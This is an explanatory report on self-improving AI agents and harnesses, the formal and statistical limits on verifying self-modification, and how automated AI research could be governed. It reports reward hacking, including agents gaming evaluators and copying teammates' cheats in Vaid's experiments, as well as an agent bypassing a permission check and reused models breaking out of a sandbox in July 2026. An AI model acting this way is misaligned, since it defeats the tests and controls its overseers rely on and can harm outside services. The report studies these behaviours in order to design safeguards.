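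where *s* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. Suppose *m* is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four descendants gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that scores only 0.4 but has none gets 0.27 × 1, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also tested one version without the archive and another in which the original agent made all the changes. Both did worse, so the archive and the self-modification each contributed. However, the starting agent was deliberately basic, and some of the gain came from features that an engineer would probably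 have added anyway, such as better file-editing tools.

Later systems vary this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well whole lineages of agents perform, and Live-SWE-agent writes new tools for itself during a task.

### Hyperagents and the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the human-written prompt that asks the model to study the agent's failures and plan one improvement. The prompt is also specific to coding. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could become a better poet without getting better at changing its own code.

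A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that proposes edits, and it can rewrite both. The model, the evaluator, the task data and the number of rounds stay fixed, as does the selection formula in the main experiments.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. Zhang and colleagues also tested them on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper. Accuracy rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-built reviewing agent. The zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. On a third task, designing the reward used to train a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

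When the researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt by hand for these two tasks, it scored 59% and 0.35. These scores were not significantly different, statistically, from the hyperagents' scores, so the main benefit of hyperagents may be that they don't need a person to rewrite the prompt.

The best evidence that an agent can get better at making improvements comes from a transfer experiment. The researchers froze improvement procedures that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, then ran them for 50 rounds to build agents that grade solutions to mathematics-olympiad problems. These agents reached 63% accuracy, while those built by the original procedure stayed at zero. Transferring the improvement procedure alone gave 62%, but transferring only the task-solving part gave 10%. The transferred procedures kept a history of scores and notes on successful changes, which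 are useful for any task.

The advantage shrank with more time. After 200 rounds in which the procedure could keep changing, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61% and those that started with the transferred procedure reached 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred procedure clearly gave a head start, but it may not have raised the final level. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

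### Three other designs from 2026

Meta-Harness uses one agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to write harnesses for other models. Claude Code could read the code, scores and full run records of every earlier attempt. In the most demanding experiment, it typically opened 82 files before proposing each new harness.

The full records, which can show why a harness failed and not just that it did, made a large difference. In a test on sorting texts into categories, such as matching symptoms to diseases, the median harness scored 50% when the writer could see the full records and about 35% when the writer saw only code and scores. Adding summaries of the records to the code and scores barely helped.

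On texts not used in the search, the best harness it found scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best one designed by people, and gave the model less than a quarter as much extra text to read. The gain on TerminalBench-2 was smaller. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for one of the two harnesses the search started from.

In *Self-Harness*, each model revises its own harness without help from a stronger model. The researchers tested three models on three benchmarks, and scores rose in all nine cases, by 3.5 to 40.6 points. The largest gain was GLM-5's rise from 44% to 85% on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent works across several apps. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the scores come from tasks that were also used to decide which edits to keep. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that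 tasks reused in this way are no longer an independent test.

Xu's system gives the agent the most freedom. The agent solves 60 tasks from five benchmarks, reads the records and can then rewrite any part of its harness. A new version has to run and stay within a cap on added lines, but it does not have to score better. After five rounds, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained about five points on new tasks from the same benchmarks. That put them roughly level with Claude Code and Codex, which professional engineers built.

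When an agent revises its own harness, feedback can compound its mistakes as well as its gains. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna lost nine points. Its first revision deleted old messages when a conversation grew long, sometimes including the user's request. Runs then took longer because the model was missing information. Luna mistook the long runs for pointless repetition and cut the saved history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

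| System | What the agent may change | What stays fixed besides the weights | Size of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Tests, archive rules, the prompt that asks for improvements | 80 rounds |
| Hyperagents | Its own code and its improvement procedure | Tests, number of rounds, usually the selection formula | 80 to 200 rounds |
| Meta-Harness | Another model's harness | Tests, the writer's own harness | About 60 harnesses in a few hours |
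| Self-Harness | Listed parts of its own harness | Tests, budget for each run | Each edit tried twice on 64 to 180 tasks |
| Xu's system | Any file in its own harness | Tests, the interface to the model | Five rounds of 60 tasks |

Most of the cost of improving a harness comes from testing, because every new harness needs a full set of agent runs. A revised harness can also cost more at first and save money later. Wei and colleagues describe an agent that built its own spreadsheet tools. Building them made the first task take 55% longer, but by the fifth task the agent had saved about 23 seconds overall. They caution that two sets of figures for this experiment disagree.

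### Do the gains carry over to other models and tasks?

A higher score after a harness revision could mean that one model wrote good changes or that another was good at using them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by pairing seven models in different combinations on three benchmarks.

It made little difference which model wrote the changes. On each benchmark, the average gain from the best model's changes was at most 3.1 points higher than from the worst model's, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, Qwen and Opus wrote almost the same instructions, and either version let Opus complete a task it had previously got only partly right.

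Which model used the changes mattered much more. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B, a mid-range model, gained 19.3 points from a base of 20.7%. Opus gained 2.6 points from a base of 74.2%, probably because it had fewer failures left to fix. Qwen3-32B, a weak model, gained only 4.4 points from a base of 3.6%. On another benchmark, it loaded the new instructions in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus, and followed them in 14% of the runs where it loaded them. Mid-range models did not always gain the most. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the stronger models in the study, had the largest gain on that second benchmark.

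Xu's results seem to conflict with this, because the stronger model in each pair produced the better harness. This is probably because the tasks differed. Lin and colleagues had models write instructions and notes, while Xu's models had to work out what went wrong across five kinds of task and write reliable control code. Recursive self-improvement requires better models to make better improvements, and that link appears weak for written advice and stronger for code.

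Some revisions do help models that weren't used to find them. Lee and colleagues developed a harness that finds similar solved problems for a model working on olympiad mathematics. They chose it using one small model, but it also helped four others, and the average gain across all five was 4.7 points. An ordinary method of searching for similar problems achieved all but 1.3 points of that gain.

Evidence that harness improvements transfer to new kinds of task is weaker. On five benchmarks that Xu had kept out of the first five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's revised harness scored 12.5 points higher on average than the original. Nearly all of this gain came from the document-search benchmark, where the original kept failing on long outputs. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. A repair helps on a new task if the old harness would have failed on it in the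 same way.

A revision can also damage skills that aren't being tested. When Xu ran two more rounds to improve the harness on a new benchmark, the agent added a rule that made one category of tasks on an older benchmark impossible. Its score on the older benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. The system had rerun 20 old tasks to catch such problems, but none belonged to the affected category.

### Higher scores without better work

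Scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with skill. The hyperagents' early progress on paper review came partly from learning the answer format. A harness can also fill up with rules that fit only the practice tasks. Xu introduced the cap on new lines because this happened in early trials.

Luck similarly inflates the score when a system tries many harnesses and reports the best. Suppose 60 harnesses are equally good, and each has a 75% chance of solving each of 89 tasks. The luckiest would probably score about 85%. Real scores vary less, because a model always solves some tasks and never solves others. But Meta-Harness used the same 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks to choose a harness and to report its final score, so luck could explain its lead of 1.7 points.

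An agent may also exploit the evaluator. Chen and colleagues report that systems that score their own output learn to game their judges. A coding agent could copy a published solution or find the file that contains the answers. Hiding the final test tasks prevents some of this, but an agent can still game the practice score that guides the search.

Xu forbade such shortcuts, added the answer files only after the agent had finished, and had a program scan every test run for suspicious behaviour. Other agents then reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed no cases of cheating. These checks support Xu's reported scores but provide little evidence about systems without those precautions. Agents that could query an evaluator freely did cheat in the safety experiment by Wen and colleagues.

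### What harness revision cannot do

A better harness helps a model use the abilities it already has. In a comparison of three models by Lin and colleagues, the strongest scored 19 to 35 points higher than the weakest on every benchmark, even when the strongest used the harness changes that helped it least and the weakest used those that helped it most.

A harness can sometimes make up for a smaller difference between models. Wei and colleagues cite a test on spreadsheet tasks in which a revised harness and a set of written instructions raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from 30% to 78%. The much stronger GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower, at 76%, with an earlier method that revised only its instructions. With the full revision, GPT-5.5 reached 86%.

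Gains also tend to run out as the harness's own faults disappear. In Xu's experiment, almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously ended in an error or timed out, and the share of runs that finished with a wrong answer did not fall. However, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously got wrong, so a harness can sometimes help a model reach better answers.

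Some weaknesses are in the model itself. Qwen3-32B's average score for following its instructions fell from 0.52 out of 1 at the start of a task to 0.13 at the end. More instructions are unlikely to help a model that stops following them, but training might. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that trains the model's weights and revises its harness together. With this system, a model with eight billion weights matched Meta-Harness's results on sorting texts without a stronger model to write its harness.

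The researchers chose to keep the weights fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper says that an agent able to edit code could also rewrite its training scripts and train a new model, but the researchers left this out because training takes so much computing power. With enough computing power and permission to use it, the same loop could also change the weights.

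## What technical limits can be put on a system that changes itself?

A system that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The strictest rule requires a mathematical proof that a change helps. Most real systems use statistical evidence from tests instead. Engineers can add restrictions that still hold when a test gives the wrong answer.

### Changing only after a proof

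The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the strictest rule in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program in which one part deals with the outside world and another searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, or statements it takes as true, that describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment and its goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. The machine works as follows:

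1. The proof searcher generates new programs, together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a new program now gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code and searching further.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.
4. Until then, the code stays as it is.

A program that took the first improvement it found could miss a better one, so a Gödel machine must prove that switching now is better than waiting. The value of waiting includes every better program it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each switch is the best choice available, provided the axioms do not contradict one another.

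The proof also has to cover how a change affects later changes, which a test score does not measure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark performance and their potential to improve themselves further.

Some proofs would be easy, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install. But the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. For the accounting company's coding agent, a proof would need axioms about what customers will do with the export button, and nobody knows how to write those. A proof also shows only that a change is an improvement as measured by the utility function. If that function rewarded closed bug reports, the machine might prove that closing them all unread was an improvement.

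*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no procedure can correctly judge every proposed change to an agent. The result is related to Rice's theorem, that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A checker can instead approve only the changes it can prove are good. If its axioms are true, it never approves a bad change, but it rejects some good ones.

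### The Löb obstacle

Approving a successor is harder when it also makes decisions by proof. Suppose the coding agent may act only after proving that the action leaves customers' ledgers intact. A proposed replacement is faster, follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The agent cannot check all of the replacement's future actions in advance, so it has to prove that any action the replacement proves safe really is safe.

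Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. It applies to any system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p* itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem at the time. A system that could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

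Let *p* be "deleting all the ledgers is safe". If the agent could prove that its replacement's safety proofs are always right, it could also prove *p*, and that every other action is safe. An agent with reliable axioms therefore cannot prove that its replacement's safety proofs are always right.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013 while studying "tiling" agents, which build successors like themselves in a repeating pattern. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their result, an agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker (proves fewer statements), so each generation would have to reason from a weaker theory than the last. The problem does not depend on the successor being cleverer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that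 an agent cannot even affirm the soundness of its own current reasoning.

Several methods partly avoid the obstacle, but each has a drawback. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests forbidding the new agent to do anything except find proofs for the old one. The old agent remains in charge, which may waste much of the new one's ability. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors, but only in environments about which they can prove certain simple facts.

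Other researchers do not require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties from one version to the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

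The obstacle therefore rules out complete self-certification, but most engineers don't need that much. A separate proof checker can still verify a particular fact about new code, such as that it never changes a ledger without first saving a copy. This works for properties that someone can state exactly, but nobody has stated "honest" or "harmless" as a theorem about a model's weights.

### Keeping test results meaningful

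Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that keeps changing how it learns can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer depends on capacity, which measures how flexible a family of prediction rules is. Capacity is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can fit perfectly, whatever the right answers are.

For example, take all the rules that call a number "high" if it is above some cut-off and "low" otherwise. We can give any single number either label by choosing the right cut-off. But no cut-off can label the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger "low", so this family of rules has a capacity of one. A family with a large capacity can fit even random labels, so a perfect fit is poor evidence that a rule will work on new examples.

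Ignoring constants, a rule's error on new examples can differ from its error on *n* examples by as much as √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the capacity.

| Capacity (*d*) | Examples (*n*) | Possible gap, √(*d*/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 2,500 | 250,000 | 0.1 |

If an agent raises its capacity from 100 to 2,500 without collecting more data, the possible gap between its accuracy in training and its accuracy on new questions grows from 10 percentage points to 50. A rule that answered every yes-or-no question correctly in training might then do no better than a coin toss on new ones. The agent would need 25 times as many examples to bring the possible gap back to 10 points.

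Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee that holds for any source of data survives self-modification only if the capacity of the whole set of rules the agent could ever reach stays within one fixed limit. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a finished program is a single fixed rule with a capacity of zero, but the set of all programs an agent could write can fit any answers. Changing the training method does not break the guarantee if the set of possible rules stays the same, but adding memory, tools or a larger network may enlarge that set.

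One proposal would require every change to pass two tests. The first is a validation margin, which requires the new version's error on separate validation examples to be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old version's. Here ε is the most that a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the smallest real gain worth having. The second is a capacity cap, which requires the new version to belong to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is below a set limit. That limit can rise as the agent gets more training data.

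Suppose ε is two points and τ is one. A change has to cut the measured error by five points, say from 20% to 15%. At worst, the old version's true error was 18% and the new version's is 17%, which is still an improvement of one point. The margin also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and no rule in the family can get below 5%, the agent can make at most 15.

With a capacity of 100, reducing ε to two percentage points takes about 250,000 validation examples, again ignoring constants. By comparison, *Self-Harness* tested its edits on at most 180 tasks.

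The guarantee also holds only if all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of customers' bug reports. Someone must also calculate an upper bound on capacity, which Wang and colleagues regard as an open problem for agents that change several parts of themselves at once. They accept that large neural networks often work far better than such worst-case formulas predict, but reply that nobody should count on this continuing, because a self-modifying agent can keep choosing more flexible versions. That is a fair reason for caution, but a cap low enough to give a useful guarantee would probably exclude today's large models.

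The cap on capacity only helps to ensure that a better test score means better performance. Capacity doesn't measure danger, so an agent below the cap could still be very good at breaking into computers.

### Why repeated testing misleads

A test that is reliable for a single edit can become unreliable when an agent tests many. Suppose a useless edit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the agent tests 50 such edits and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. On average, two or three will pass. The agent then builds its next edits on changes that did nothing.

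Making the test stricter helps. If each useless edit has only a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance of any false pass among 50 falls to about 5%. But a stricter test needs a larger improvement or more data. Under a rule that Wei and colleagues derive, an agent should accept an edit only if its measured improvement is greater than

√(2 ln(*KT*/δ) / *m*)

where *K* is the number of edits tried in each round, *T* is the number of rounds, *m* is the number of fresh test tasks per round, and δ is the acceptable chance of making any mistake. With 500 tasks and δ at 5%, a single edit has to improve the score by 11 points. If the agent tries five edits in each of ten rounds, every edit has to improve it by 17 points. To accept a five-point improvement, the developer would need about 5,500 fresh tasks per round.

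The tasks have to be fresh because an agent that has seen earlier results can adapt to the quirks of the test, even if the answers stay secret. But Wang and colleagues allow a developer to reuse one validation set if the thresholds and the family of possible versions are fixed beforehand. Their margin accounts for every version in the family, which is partly why it requires so many examples.

Small losses can also add up. If a rule allows each update to lower the system's score on older tasks by one point, 20 updates could lower it by 20 points without breaking the rule.

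*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers an endless series of updates. A checker must become ever stricter to keep the expected number of harmful updates it accepts finite. If it cannot distinguish some harmful updates from good ones, the expected number of good updates it accepts is then finite too. No real system makes endless updates, but the result shows that a developer who wants both low total risk and continued improvement needs better tests over time.

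### Protecting the evaluator

None of these statistical rules works if the agent can change the test. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for improving may come under pressure to weaken the rule that restrains it. If the agent can revise that rule, another rule is needed to protect it, and so on. They do not claim to have solved this regress. Engineers usually address the problem by putting the safeguard where the agent cannot change it. In Wei and colleagues' framework, an agent may revise its own internal checks, but the final scoring and the records behind it stay outside the code it can edit.

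A protected evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. If each version's score could differ from its real quality by up to three points, Wei and colleagues' rule requires another six points of improvement. Measuring that difference requires separate evidence, such as independent human assessment.

An incomplete evaluator can even favor dangerous updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) gives the example of two proposed updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. Picking at random would give an average of 20%. If the evaluator counts only completed tasks, and the riskier update completes more of them, the agent will adopt that update and its 30% rate. A developer can detect this bias only by keeping the rejected updates and testing them too.

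Some changes to a test are useful, such as adding the accounting company's missing test for empty ledgers. Gong and colleagues recommend running saved versions of the agent through both the old and the new tests. Suppose version 5 scored 80 on the old tests and version 6 scores 90 on the new ones. If version 5 scores 92 on the new tests, the new tests are easier and version 6 is worse than version 5. Gong and colleagues also want an authority that the update cannot modify or replace to approve changes to the tests.

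### Limits on edits, permissions and spending

Developers can restrict how much an agent changes at once. Xu's cap on new lines of code, for example, fell in steps from 500 in the first round to 100 by the fifth. The old harness also stayed in use if a new one failed a few basic checks. But a limit on lines is crude, because one line can do a lot of damage, and Xu's cap did not count deleted lines. GPT-5.6 Luna made its harness worse while staying within the limit.

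Permissions are a stronger restriction. Wei and colleagues write that "creating capabilities must not confer authority". If the coding agent writes a tool that can issue refunds, the tool should not come with access to the company's bank account. Someone outside the agent has to grant that access, preferably for one task and a short time. Similarly, an agent limited to spending $100 a day cannot rent $10,000 worth of computing, however good it has become at using it. For robots, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the editable code.

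These limits do not require anyone to predict what the agent will learn to do, but they assume the surrounding software is secure. A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system might also find one in the system that confines it.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. One update might let the coding agent read customer records to answer questions, while another publishes its error messages on a public website. Together they could leak the records. Gong and colleagues recommend testing updates in a separate copy of the system before installing them, but they consider the safety of combined updates an unsolved problem.

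### Undoing a change

A developer who saves every version of a harness can restore an earlier one if something goes wrong, but reversing what the faulty version has already done is harder.

Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets past a permission check to complete a repair, then saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent uses the skill in later tasks, and a new model is trained on records of that work. Deleting the skill does not remove the behavior from the new model. To be able to recover, the developer has to record where each update came from, who or what approved it, and which later tools and models depend on it. Even then, removing everything the skill affected could also remove useful abilities.

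Software cannot undo some effects. If a medical system causes a patient to miss a chance of treatment, restoring an old version of the system does not bring that chance back. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend requiring approval before an agent takes consequential actions, in addition to being able to roll back its code.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Limits designed for one agent can fail when many agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, so an agent could pass that test only by cheating. The instructions forbade code written for particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

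These are the results for Luna, taken from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
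| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |

Acceptance seems to have acted as permission to cheat, because the single sentence about how acceptance worked raised cheating among agents with no teammates' work to copy. But the shared record also showed agents a method that passed the test, which may explain why even rejected cheats spread.

The AI reviewer's result matters most for designing safeguards. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheats still broke the rule. A system that revises harnesses could have the same problem if it shows its agents a full record of failed attempts. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Removing them could also make the harnesses worse, since Lee and colleagues found that full records of earlier attempts led to much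 better harnesses. One compromise would be to move confirmed cheats to a log that auditors can read but agents cannot.

The habit partly carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation may remove most of the effect, as long as nobody trains a model on the cheating.

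Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the overall share reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

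Warnings worked better when they came before a cheat had been accepted. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach other agents before then.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so good behavior from one model doesn't guarantee it from the same company's other models.

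The percentages do not measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the comparison between agents working alone and in teams used the same model weights. A developer who tested Luna only on its own would have seen it cheat 7% of the time, with no warning that the rate rose to 94% in teams.

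## How could harness design and automated research be governed?

A rule has to apply to something an enforcer can find and control. A government could regulate the chips used for AI research, model weights, harness code, the right to use a model for research, or the publication of results.

| What a rule could cover | Who holds it | How visible it is | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and large AI developers | Data centres are easy to find, but outsiders can't see what the chips are doing | Nobody can copy a chip, only buy or rent one |
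| Weights | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | Hidden while the developer keeps them private | Anyone who obtains the file can copy it |
| Harness code | Anyone who writes or downloads it | Often public, but private changes leave no trace outside | Copying takes seconds |
| Access to a model for research | The developer, unless the weights are public | The developer's logs can show who used the model and how | Users can share accounts, but the developer can close them |
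| Publication | Researchers and their employers | Fully visible once it happens | Readers can reuse a method at once, and nobody can take it back |

Computing power is the easiest of these to limit, and most laws on frontier models start from how much a developer used in training. Restricting access works well when customers rent a model, because the developer can cut them off. Inside an AI company, though, the people who grant access are often the ones who want it. Limits on publication would mainly affect universities, since the leading companies already keep most of their methods secret.

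### Why harnesses are hard to control

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a few hundred lines of code that have a coding agent try to improve the training of a small language model. The agent changes the training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Together, these changes made training a larger but still fairly small model 11% faster.

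An 11% gain on a small model is not dangerous, but Karpathy needed no special access to get it. The method also spread quickly. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, left AutoResearch running overnight on his company's data. By 13 March, according to Willison (2026), Lütke and David Cortés had released a plugin that brought the method to another coding agent.

It is hard to see what rule could have applied here. Deleting the original code would not have removed the copies. A licensing requirement for "research harnesses" would have covered hobbyists, and probably engineers who use the same loop to speed up a website.

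Harnesses also raise the ability of models that are already in use. To compare this effect with a larger training run, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes the calculation:

1. Measure how well a model performs without the addition.
2. Measure how well it performs with the addition.
3. Estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that reaches the second score without the addition, and divide this by the amount used to train the original.

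Suppose a model trained with 10^25 operations solves 40% of a set of tasks alone and 60% in a new harness. Without the harness, a model would have to be trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to solve 60%, so the harness has a gain of five. Most of the scaffolding, tools, prompting methods and similar additions reviewed in the 2023 paper had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20.

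These estimates are rough. Each applies to particular benchmarks and to models that are now old. The gains from several additions may also overlap, so multiplying them could greatly overstate the total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the gain from training methods can also depend on how much computing power the developer uses.

A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exempt a model trained with 3 × 10^25, but even a fivefold gain from a harness could make that model perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators add a safety buffer for later improvements. A tenfold buffer would lower this threshold to 10^25. The paper says additions are unlikely to lift a model past several generations of larger ones, so the buffer would not have to grow without limit.

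A regulator has to test a model in the best harness available, and test it again when a much better one appears, because testing the weights alone can miss what the model can do in a harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained "student" models to match a "teacher" model that worked in a harness. Students of the same size as their teachers fell short, but the gap narrowed or closed when the students were larger, the written reasoning was longer or the harness was simpler.

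### Rules inside a company

Rules for automated research are easiest to apply at frontier developers, because each has the chips, the unreleased weights and the research agents in one place.

A person cannot approve every experiment. At ten minutes each, reviewing AutoResearch's 700 experiments would take about 117 hours, more than twice as long as the agent spent running them. A company could instead approve limits on what an agent can do. For example, an agent might be free to edit training code and its own notes, but need a named person's permission for a new tool, a larger computing budget or any change to its evaluator.

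The company also needs a record of each change to an agent, so that staff can trace the effects of a fault they discover later. The record should include the agent's performance before and after the change, and agents should not be able to edit it.

People who build a research agent benefit if it passes its tests, so a different team should choose the tests and keep some of them hidden. The agent's software also has to be separated from the evaluator's. In the safety experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents that could query the evaluator freely used it to work out the correct answers.

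An incident in July 2026 shows why research agents may need restricted computing clusters. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running code. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A cluster with no internet connection could keep such an attack inside the company. It would also cut agents off from papers and software they need, so staff would have to bring these in and check them.

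The July models had not been released, so a risk assessment just before release would have come too late. One company's framework, published by METR (2025), sets trigger points for light and full evaluations throughout development and deployment. For research agents, a major change to the harness should be one of the triggers, even if the weights are the same.

All these rules hold only as long as the company is committed to them. Anthropic issued five new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in a fast-moving field, but outsiders need a way to check which rules are in force and whether staff follow them.

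### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Most outside reviewers see only what the company sends them. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) relied partly on an internal review, some monitoring results and a list of questions from a staff survey, all supplied by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much wider role, in which evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees.

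To assess automated research, evaluators would need the strongest internal models, the logs of research agents and the records of changes to the agents' harnesses. They would also need to know how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped a check of this division from METR's autumn assessment, so even a company that invites evaluators in may not give them everything they need.

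In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. Such disclosures let readers know that evidence is missing, but not check it.

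In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those people.

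Gyges is right about authority, since METR cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks were low. An evaluator without legal power can still give a government reasons to act, if the company lets it publish them.

There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and an evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to upset the company it evaluates.

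Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can compare a company's books with agreed standards, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that the company trained the model to do well on them. If Cotra is right, embedded evaluators can do more good for now by publishing evidence than by certifying that a company is safe.

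### What existing law covers

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks to the state, normally every three months.

SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer spends on fine-tuning and other material modifications towards its 10^26 threshold. A new harness adds nothing to this total because it involves no training. Each large developer also explains in its framework how it decides whether a modified model needs a new disclosure.

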